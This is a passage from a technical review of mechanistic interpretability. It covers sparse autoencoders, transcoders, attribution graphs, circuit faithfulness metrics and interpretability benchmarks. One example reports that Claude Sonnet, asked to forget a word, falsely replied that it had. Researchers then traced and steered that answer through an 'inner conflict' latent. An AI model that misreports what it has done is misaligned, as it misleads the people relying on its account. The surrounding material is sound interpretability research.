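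*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both effects using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. To detect splitting, it compared how well the best single latent and the best pair of latents predicted the letter. The pair did much better for "L", which showed that the feature had split, but hardly better for "N". Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents, the two changes researchers had been pursuing.

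The standard scores can improve even as absorption gets worse. In one set of runs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using ten times as much training data raised the loss recovered only from 97.2 to 97.7 per cent, while the measured rate of absorption rose from 10.8 to 19.1 per cent.

### Are the latents the model's own units?

If a model has a definite set of features, different attempts to extract them should give similar results. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different random starting points and made a dictionary for each. They paired every latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other that was active on the most similar tokens. The median correlation between paired latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that the latents were not just artefacts of the method.

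In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's initial weights. With about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents appeared in both dictionaries. TopK dictionaries depended on the seed more than ReLU ones did, even with the same number of active latents. A latent that appears in only one run could still correspond to something real, since each run may find a different part of a very large set of features, but a single dictionary is not a definitive list of the model's features.

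In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the latents are complete and indivisible. To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace latents already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. To test indivisibility, they trained a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions. It split many latents into simpler ones. For example, "Einstein" became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

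This is the same ambiguity as in the recipe example, but in a real model. An activation for Einstein might be one feature or the sum of three, and the sparsity penalty favours a single latent whether or not the model uses it as a single feature. The researcher's choices of dictionary size and penalty strength help determine what counts as one feature.

The evidence that latents are meaningful at all is also in doubt. Researchers usually check thousands of latents automatically. One language model writes a description from text examples where a latent is active, and a model then uses it to predict where the latent will be active in new text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to latents from untrained transformers with random weights. These latents scored about as well as those from trained models.

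This result is not so strange, because even a random transformer's activations carry information about the current token and its neighbours, and text has plenty of structure for an autoencoder to pick up. Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control by shuffling their model's weights. Many of the resulting latents responded to single words, and the others were active on seemingly arbitrary pieces of text. By inspecting latents by hand, they could tell the shuffled model from the trained one, which automatic scores evidently can't be relied on to do. Training the autoencoder may also matter less than expected. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe work in which dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

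These controls undermine the claim that a readable latent reflects something the model has learned. They matter much less for experiments like the one on the code-error latent, where changing a latent altered the output as its description predicted. Steering couldn't make a random transformer report a bug, because a random transformer can't produce meaningful text.

### Known and unknown concepts

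The latents could still be useful even if they are not the model's own units. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They used the latents to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. They compared the latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations with labelled examples.

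The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of request. A classifier that used only the best single latent couldn't fit the training examples. A classifier that used about twenty latents fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds of request. Using dictionaries trained on chat data closed roughly half of that gap. The team then gave dictionary research a lower priority.

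The training data explains part of the failure. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on ordinary web text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have them. But anyone who defends dictionary learning this way has to accept that its units depend on the text the researcher chose.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that such tests use dictionaries for the wrong task. Someone who already knows the concept and has labelled examples should train a probe. A dictionary needs no labels, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

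Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it falsely replied that it had. One latent active just before the answer represented inner conflict and dilemmas, which they say they might not have predicted. When they increased that latent's activation, the model replied with the word and an explanation that it couldn't forget. They also built probes from the same few examples they had used to find latents. They couldn't interpret any of these probes from the text that activated them most strongly, and most of the probes failed to steer the model as intended.

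Dictionary learning doesn't require researchers to guess in advance which concepts a model uses, whereas a probe tests for a concept they have already chosen. In a model trained on the board game Othello, researchers first looked for directions meaning "black has a piece here" or "white has a piece here". The model actually distinguished the pieces of the player whose turn it was from the opponent's, which a probe for piece color would have missed.

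The reply is partly convincing, because the DeepMind test used a known concept with plenty of labels, where a probe ought to win. But a dictionary used for discovery can only suggest hypotheses, which then need separate tests. The absence of a latent also proves little, since one dictionary had no latents for 40 per cent of London's boroughs.

### From a feature to its computation

Templeton and colleagues found one latent in Sonnet that seems close to a step in a program. It is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is also active on the name of a function "bar" that only calls another function, "foo", if "foo" adds, but not if "foo" multiplies. When the researchers increased the latent's activation while Sonnet evaluated a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3, the sum of the two numbers.

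This is good evidence that Sonnet represents "this function adds" and uses it. But it doesn't show how Sonnet gets from "bar" to "foo" to addition. An attention head might fetch the result of an earlier analysis of "foo", or later layers might reprocess the definition each time "bar" appears. Either could produce the same activation at the middle layer, and the autoencoder would then give the same latents.

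The encoder contains a formula for the latent, but this doesn't explain how Sonnet produces the activation, because the formula starts from the finished activation and Sonnet never runs it. Sonnet computes the activation in the attention heads and MLPs of earlier layers. Sharkey and colleagues point out that dictionary learning decomposes the activations that go into and come out of a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves. To explain the addition latent, researchers would have to connect it to latents in earlier layers through the model's weights. The MLPs in between make this difficult, because each latent's effect on a neuron depends on what else is active. Transcoders are an attempt to get around this problem.

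## How are learned features linked into circuits?

The most direct way to link latents is to apply the methods for finding circuits of attention heads and MLPs, with latents as the parts. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues did this by training sparse autoencoders at several places in each layer. They then used gradients, much as edge attribution patching does, to estimate how much each latent affects the output and how much of that effect passes through each later latent. The graph also needs a node for whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct, which *What is the functional role of SAE errors* calls an error node.

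The edges of such a graph can be much harder to interpret than its latents. When GPT-2 small completes "Copyright (C", the latent with the largest final effect correctly promotes closing parentheses. But the latents that feed it most strongly don't explain why it is active. Some have no clear meaning, and another relates to casual exclamations. Across five familiar phrases, the top latent matched the model's prediction only twice. Five prompts on one small model are weak evidence, but if the latents feeding a readable latent don't help explain it, the graph's edges add little to a list of its latents.

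Edges based on gradients also hold only for the input on which they were computed. Suppose a latent adds 2 to the input of an MLP neuron that passes on positive values and blocks negative ones. If the neuron's other inputs sum to 1, the latent raises its output from 1 to 3, but if they sum to −4, the neuron outputs zero with or without the latent. A latent usually acts through many neurons, so its effect on a later latent changes from one text to the next.

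### A fixed link between latents

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around the neurons by imitating the whole MLP. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

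where TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output and *z* its latents.

Each latent reads from the residual stream along its encoder vector *e* and writes to it along its decoder vector *d*. At a given token position, the direct contribution of latent *i* to latent *j* in a later layer is therefore

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

Unlike the activation of latent *i*, the product in brackets doesn't depend on the text, so researchers can compute it from the weights without running the model. They can compute the link between a latent and every token in the vocabulary the same way. For one latent in GPT-2 small's first MLP, the most strongly linked tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to Polish and similar surnames.

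Transcoder latents are about as interpretable as those of sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison on a layer of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 autoencoder latents.

The fixed product covers only the direct path at one position. If the earlier latent is at a different token, an attention head has to carry its output across. The link then also depends on how strongly the head attends to that token, which varies with the text.

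### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic turned this idea into a full procedure in *Circuit Tracing*. They first changed the transcoder, because when each layer has its own, the same concept tends to reappear in successive layers. For example, one path for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" ran through seven latents that all represented Copenhagen.

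A cross-layer transcoder avoids this repetition by letting a latent write to its own layer and all later ones. If *x* is the residual stream at layer *ℓ* and *ŷ* the transcoder's estimate of that layer's MLP output, then

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

In graphs for the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders.

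Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. The largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original was correct and no more than 80 per cent confident. Small errors in early layers can grow as later layers build on them.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder missed in each MLP's output, and freeze the attention shares and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. The corrected version matches the original output on that prompt exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

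The attribution graph describes this corrected version. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a latent *s* to a later latent *t* has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t},$$

where *J* describes how the frozen model carries a vector from layer *ℓ* at the position of *s* to the layer and position of *t*. The incoming edges of a latent add up to its total input, which it compares with its threshold.

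### A three-node graph by hand

One of the real graphs explains how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A much smaller version, with invented numbers, needs only a "Michael Jordan" latent, a "basketball" latent and the output score of "basketball". Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers:

- The Jordan latent has activation 2 at the token "Jordan" and writes along (1, 2).
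- An attention head at the final position gives "Jordan" a share of 0.5 and copies its vector unchanged.
- The basketball latent, at the final position, reads along (2, 1), has a threshold of 3 and writes along (0, 1).
- The output score reads along (1, 2).

| Edge | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan → basketball latent | 2 × 0.5 × (1×2 + 2×1) | 4 |
| Basketball latent → score | 4 × (0×1 + 1×2) | 8 |
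| Jordan → score | 2 × 0.5 × (1×1 + 2×2) | 5 |

The basketball latent's input of 4 is above its threshold, so its activation is 4, and the output score is 8 + 5 = 13.

The edges describe what happened on this prompt, but they don't directly give the effect of changing a latent. If the Jordan latent is halved, the basketball latent receives only 2 and switches off. The score falls to 2.5, whereas halving every edge would suggest 6.5. The calculation also assumes that the head still gives "Jordan" half of its attention, which may be false in the original model.

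### Pruning, grouping and testing

A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To find the important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and scale those entering each node so that they add up to one. They then add up the strengths of all paths from a node to the output. If *A* is the matrix of scaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

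In the three-node graph, the basketball latent has an influence of 8/13, or 62 per cent. The Jordan latent has an influence of 100 per cent, because it supplies the other 38 per cent directly and is the only input to the basketball latent.

Pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. For one prompt, reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. Pruned nodes count as error nodes.

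Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, measured a similar trade-off on the indirect object task. They recovered about 30 per cent of Llama-3.2-1B's preference for the right name when they kept 50 latent activations per prompt, and 43 per cent when they kept 200. Ranking latents by their separate effects undervalues those that matter mainly in combination, as it does for edges between heads and MLPs.

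Even a pruned graph has many near-duplicate nodes, which researchers merge by hand into groups called supernodes. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so they can be merged. In the simplified graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate latents that promote their first letters, and those latents feed a group that promotes "DAG".

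To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group's activations in the original model and checked the effect on later groups. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group for "say DA_", as expected from the graph. This is good evidence that the groups affect one another, but the test was lenient because they kept attention fixed during the interventions and, for each group, used the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output.

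In broader tests, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of real ablations. The same change to the corrected replacement and the original model had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for identifying which latents influence which others than for estimating the size of effects across many layers.

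### A test on the greater-than task

The greater-than task in GPT-2 small is a useful check on circuit tracing because Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already worked out much of the mechanism by patching. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents on the model and built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then examined the most influential latents on prompts with about a hundred other starting years.

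The graph identified relevant latents without any hand-designed patching experiments. Several of these latents promoted later years and suppressed earlier ones. One of them is also active in ordinary text just before the largest number in a series, including series of prices and percentages.

The latents showed less clearly how the model makes the comparison itself. The individual neurons that Hanna and colleagues studied change which years they promote as the starting year changes. The latent with the strongest link to the output "18" instead promotes high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it favours 62 even when the starting year is 1790. Other latents work only for narrow ranges of starting years. One is active only from 6 to 14, and another had an effect only at 11. These narrow latents look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a general comparison.

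The graph also contains influential latents with no obvious role in the task. One promotes even numbers after odd starting years, and in other text it activates before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Another promotes low years, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

Choosing latents from a single prompt may explain some of this. Goodfire suggests that averaging over several prompts might remove irrelevant latents. Goodfire also measured each latent's direct effect on the output in isolation, so it could have missed a comparison that depends on several latents together. The test shows that a graph can identify useful pieces of a known mechanism without revealing how they combine into a rule for every starting year.

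### Where attention goes unexplained

When attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did, which is the most interesting step in some computations. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the score of "Sally" as the next word, but not that the model attended to it because it follows "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues' older analysis of induction heads does explain this. In another example, a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

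Attention is harder to trace because a head's score depends on two positions at once. Suppose latents with activations *a* and decoder vectors *d* make up the stream at the current position, and latents with activations *b* and decoder vectors *g* make up the stream at an earlier one. Ignoring normalisation, the attention score is proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\; d_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, g_j .$$

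Each term belongs to a pair of latents. In the example, an important pair would be "the current token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt". With a hundred active latents at each position, each head has 10,000 terms for every pair of positions.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later developed this approach in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), and Shu, Ge and colleagues worked on replacing attention as well as MLPs in *Bridging the Attention Gap* (2026). But much of the available software doesn't yet do either. The tools released with *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) can train a cross-layer transcoder for a billion-parameter model in 17 hours on eight GPUs. The graphs they produce still keep attention fixed, and the paper lists tracing it as an important next step.

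### Unexplained error and one graph per prompt

An error node can influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produced its value. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware whose spelling and capitals were scrambled. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it, because almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes.

Better training has reduced this problem only a little. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the total number of active latents per token and let training determine how they were divided among layers. Their best dictionary for the open model Qwen3-8B still left 27 per cent of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained. When they traced every path backwards from the output, 62 per cent of the influence came from the prompt's tokens and 38 per cent came from error nodes.

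In principle, the products between decoder and encoder vectors, which are the same for every prompt, could give one graph for all prompts instead of a separate graph for each. But millions of latents share the residual stream, so two latents can have a large product even if they are never active together. Many of the strongest links from one "say a game name" latent made no apparent sense.

Ameisen and colleagues weighted each link by how often its two latents are active together. This made more of the links readable, but it hides inhibition, because two latents are seldom active together if one reliably switches the other off. Restricting the analysis to two-digit addition worked better and made most links readable, but few tasks have a set of inputs small enough to list in full.

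Graphs from different prompts are also hard to combine, because different latents may do the same job. For example, no single latent was active on all twelve prompts in a set that Haiku completes with "during". Someone would have to decide which latents count as the same step before merging the graphs into a procedure.

### Does the transcoder skip steps?

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the cross-layer design can hide intermediate steps. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes "exactly one of *a* and *b* is true, and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true". The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines the results.

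A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly on all sixteen possible inputs, but it never activated a second-layer latent. Eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's answer directly. Ablating the network's real second-layer neuron destroyed the answer, so the transcoder's one-step account is wrong. Using a separate transcoder for each layer kept the second step visible.

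The training penalty encourages this shortcut. The penalty depends on a latent's activation multiplied by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a latent with activation 1 writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, this product is 1. Writing an equally long vector to a second layer raises it only to √2, or about 1.41, while using a separate latent for the second layer would bring the total to 2. The transcoder can therefore often reduce its penalty by extending an early latent instead of activating a later one. A TopK dictionary limits only the number of active latents, so the extra decoder vector does not count toward the limit.

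Larger models show signs of the same effect. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while separate transcoders trained together had active latents spread evenly across layers. Zhuo and colleagues also found more active latents in the first layers than the difficulty of reconstructing those layers would suggest, and fewer than one per token in the last.

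The two kinds of transcoder can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Given the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from a standard software licence, Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". Separate transcoders revealed latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph contained no matching latents and suggested that the model had memorised the licence.

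A reader replied that this might show only that the cross-layer transcoder missed one latent. Lange and colleagues answered that they are worried about exactly this kind of missing intermediate latent. They concede that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the separate transcoders could be wrong instead. To test this directly, they suggest breaking the connection between the layers in question. If the behaviour survives, the layers may only be repeating the same feature, but if it fails, the later layer needs the earlier result.

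The problem occurs in the toy model, and the training penalty gives a plausible reason to expect it elsewhere, but how often it misleads researchers is unknown. One possible remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, but a reader who tried this while training transcoders for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers.

### Describing graphs automatically

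Reading and grouping the nodes by hand takes a lot of work, so Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated it in *ADAG*. Their experiments use MLP neurons as nodes, but the method also works with latents. For each node, they measure how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the node contributes to each likely output token. An algorithm groups nodes with similar profiles across many prompts. A language model then writes descriptions of each group, and a second model tries to predict the group's profile from the description alone.

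A model and an expert each described eight hand-made groups from a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their descriptions of the inputs did about equally well, with average correlations of 0.77 for the model and 0.78 for the expert. For effects on the output, the model's descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65.

The full pipeline also found groups of neurons with the expected effects. Setting a "Dallas Texas" group to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that leads the model to give dangerous advice about pills. Setting a group labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised the rate of harmful answers from 28 to 88 per cent.

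But a good score on these tests doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Another group in the pill experiment was labeled "urgent medication reminders", and zeroing it eliminated the harmful answers. Although this result fits the label, the researchers concluded that the group seems to help the model follow instructions in general.

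## How can a recovered circuit be checked?

Researchers don't know the correct circuits in ordinary language models, so they check a proposed circuit by experiment. They usually ablate everything outside it and compare the output with the full model's. Wang and colleagues used three criteria to check their indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. *F*(*M*) is the full model's average score on the task, such as the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. *F*(*C*) is the score with everything outside the circuit *C* ablated, and *C* ∖ *K* is the circuit without a set of parts *K*.

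| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M)-F(C)\rvert$ is small |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(M\setminus K)-F(C\setminus K)\rvert$ is small for every set *K* of parts of the circuit |
| Minimality | for every part *v* of the circuit, there is some set *K* of its other parts for which $\lvert F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\rvert$ is large |

Completeness matters because a model can have backup parts. A circuit without the backup name movers could still match the model's output. But if a researcher removes the three main name movers from both, the circuit has nothing left to raise the score of "Mary", while the full model still has its backups. Minimality also allows for backups, since a backup head counts as necessary if it matters once other heads are gone.

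All three criteria compare only outputs, so a good faithfulness score is weaker evidence than the name suggests.

### How the ablation changes the score

The score also depends on what replaces the parts outside the circuit. Suppose a circuit contributes 4 to a logit difference, and the one head outside it contributes 3 on the original prompt, so the full model's difference is 7. Suppose also that this head contributes 1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on average. The circuit then recovers 57 per cent of the full difference if the head's output is set to zero, 71 per cent if it is replaced with its corrupted value, and 86 per cent if it is replaced with its average.

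Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They also retested the indirect object circuit, which had originally scored 87 per cent. When they ablated individual edges instead of whole heads, at the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the median score was well over 100 per cent. This means the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Other procedures gave scores below zero.

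A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays had an accuracy of 0 per cent when the rest of the model received activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among the three possible sports. Those activations supplied a wrong answer, whereas average activations would have supplied no particular answer. The original study aimed to locate the recall step, not to find every part involved, so this result doesn't refute it.

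The score even depends on whether one averages before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 per cent, although it matches the model on neither prompt. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50 and 300, gives 175 per cent. Miller and colleagues found this problem in the real circuit, which matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts.

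Some procedures give different results because they test different things. In a small model compiled from a known program, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting it to zero destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but replacing it with the value from another prompt of the same length changes nothing, so the edge can be left out. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods that use corrupted prompts, and all three seemed to miss edges when compared with an answer key based on setting edges to zero. When the answer key used the same method of ablation as the searches, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

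### Tests against chance

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing what other parts of the model would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict statistical tests to six circuits:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the inputs. The tolerance was 10 percentage points.
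- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should usually matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits in compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a toy transformer | fail | pass | pass |
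| Python documentation, in a toy transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is so demanding that a circuit that recovered 95 per cent of the logit difference on every prompt would fail, because the full model would always do slightly better. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because it means only that the test detected no problem. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss one.

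Their looser comparisons gave more favourable results. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model, so they do include parts that matter. But they were larger than necessary, since about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

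### Models with known circuits

Researchers need models with known circuits to test whether a search method picks the right edges. Compiled models have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, unlike those of trained models. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 86 small transformers trained to follow chosen circuits.

Each training step replaces one part's activation with its value from a second input, and makes the matching change in the intended algorithm. The training penalises the transformer if its output then differs from the algorithm's. It also penalises any change in the transformer's output when the activation of a part outside the circuit is replaced. Without this second penalty, parts outside the circuit ended up affecting the output.

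On 16 of these models, ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing, an older method that learns which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had shown little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC, but the version without integrated gradients did poorly.

Gupta and colleagues regard these models as a minimum test, because each runs only one algorithm and a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large model. The plain gradient method's failure may not carry over to large models, though, because the test models' gradients were unusually small, perhaps because of how they were trained. The models are also hard to produce. When Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 programs to the collection, only 8 of the resulting models passed their checks.

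### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on ordinary language models as well, using four tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measure faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where *m* is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. To avoid judging a method by one arbitrary circuit size, they compute *f* for circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges. If *C*ₖ is the circuit containing a fraction *k* of the edges, the distance from the full model is

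$$\int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert \, dk.$$

A perfect method scores 0. These are some of the results:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
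| Learning which edges to keep | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients performed best on average. Real patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the gradient methods only approximate it. Real patching was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, and it also ignores how edges act together.

The distance barely reflects the quality of the small circuits that people can hope to read. A method whose circuits were useless with less than 1 per cent of the edges and perfect with more would score about 0.01, because the small sizes make up so little of the range.

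The benchmark's other half tests whether a model represents a particular variable. The researcher writes down an algorithm and proposes that certain directions in a hidden vector hold one of the algorithm's variables. This is a claim of causal abstraction, which means the algorithm is a simplified description of the network that also predicts the effects of interventions.

For example, the algorithm for two-digit addition might have a variable for the carried 1. Adding 17 and 25 involves a carry, but adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If the researcher replaces the carry in the first sum with the 0 from the second, the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42. An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the model by copying the activations along the proposed directions from its run on the second sum into its run on the first. The proposal passes on this pair if the model also outputs 32, and its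 accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree.

Mueller and colleagues compared three ways to choose the directions: raw coordinates of the hidden vector (which they call neurons), SAE latents, and directions trained specifically to match the algorithm's variable. The accuracies are percentages, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Model | Raw coordinates | SAE latents | Trained directions |
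|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a science question | Gemma-2 2B | 63 | 54 | 76 |
| Country of a city | Llama-3.1 8B | 53 | 50 | 58 |
| Carry in addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 47 | 38 | 54 |

Latents scored below raw coordinates in all sixteen comparisons, by 1 to 14 points. These tests cover only known variables, not the discovery of unexpected concepts. But if latents were the model's own variables, swapping them should work better than swapping arbitrary coordinates.

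No method found the carry reliably, and the results for Gemma were at chance. The models may add without a carry, or they may store it in a form that these methods can't find.

### Can several explanations pass the same tests?

Suppose an explanation passes every test. It may still not be the model's own algorithm, for the following reason:

1. Researchers accept an explanation if it reproduces the model's outputs and predicts the effects of chosen interventions.
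2. For the same model and behaviour, several incompatible explanations can do this.
3. The tests then give no reason to prefer one of them.
4. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that the researcher has found the model's algorithm.

The second premise needs evidence. A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how it can be true. The network has two binary inputs and six parts, and combines the parts with XOR (⊕), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

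$$\underbrace{x_2}_{v_1} \oplus \underbrace{x_1}_{v_2} \oplus \underbrace{x_1}_{v_3} \oplus \underbrace{(x_1 \oplus x_2)}_{v_4} \oplus \underbrace{(x_1 \oplus x_2)}_{v_5} \oplus \underbrace{(x_2 \oplus x_2)}_{v_6} = x_2.$$

One circuit is *v*₁ alone, which copies the second input. Another is *v*₂ with *v*₄, which computes the same output by combining *x*₁ with *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂. Both circuits are correct on every input. Both are also complete, because removing any of a circuit's parts changes its output exactly as it changes the full network's, and minimal, because every part is necessary.

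Several explanations can also fit a trained network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Many of its circuits reproduce the function perfectly, and each can be interpreted in several ways. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for matches in the network. They tested only two, and both matched perfectly under interchange interventions, each in several places.

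If the same algorithm appears in two places, the network may contain two working copies of it. Two different algorithms that both match perfectly are a more serious problem. The experiments don't show how common this is in language models, but larger networks have far more possible circuits, and GPT-2 has redundant parts, such as its backup heads.

The freedom to choose how activations correspond to variables also makes a recovered circuit harder to check. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. Intuitively, the mapping can perform the computation itself. For example, if a hidden vector still contains both numbers being added, a complex enough mapping can calculate the carry from them, even if the model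 never does.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, which are too simple to do much calculation. But this means assuming that models store their variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. For example, a linear search may overlook the missing carry if the model stores it nonlinearly, while an unrestricted search would find a carry whether or not the model uses one.

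### Ruling out false explanations

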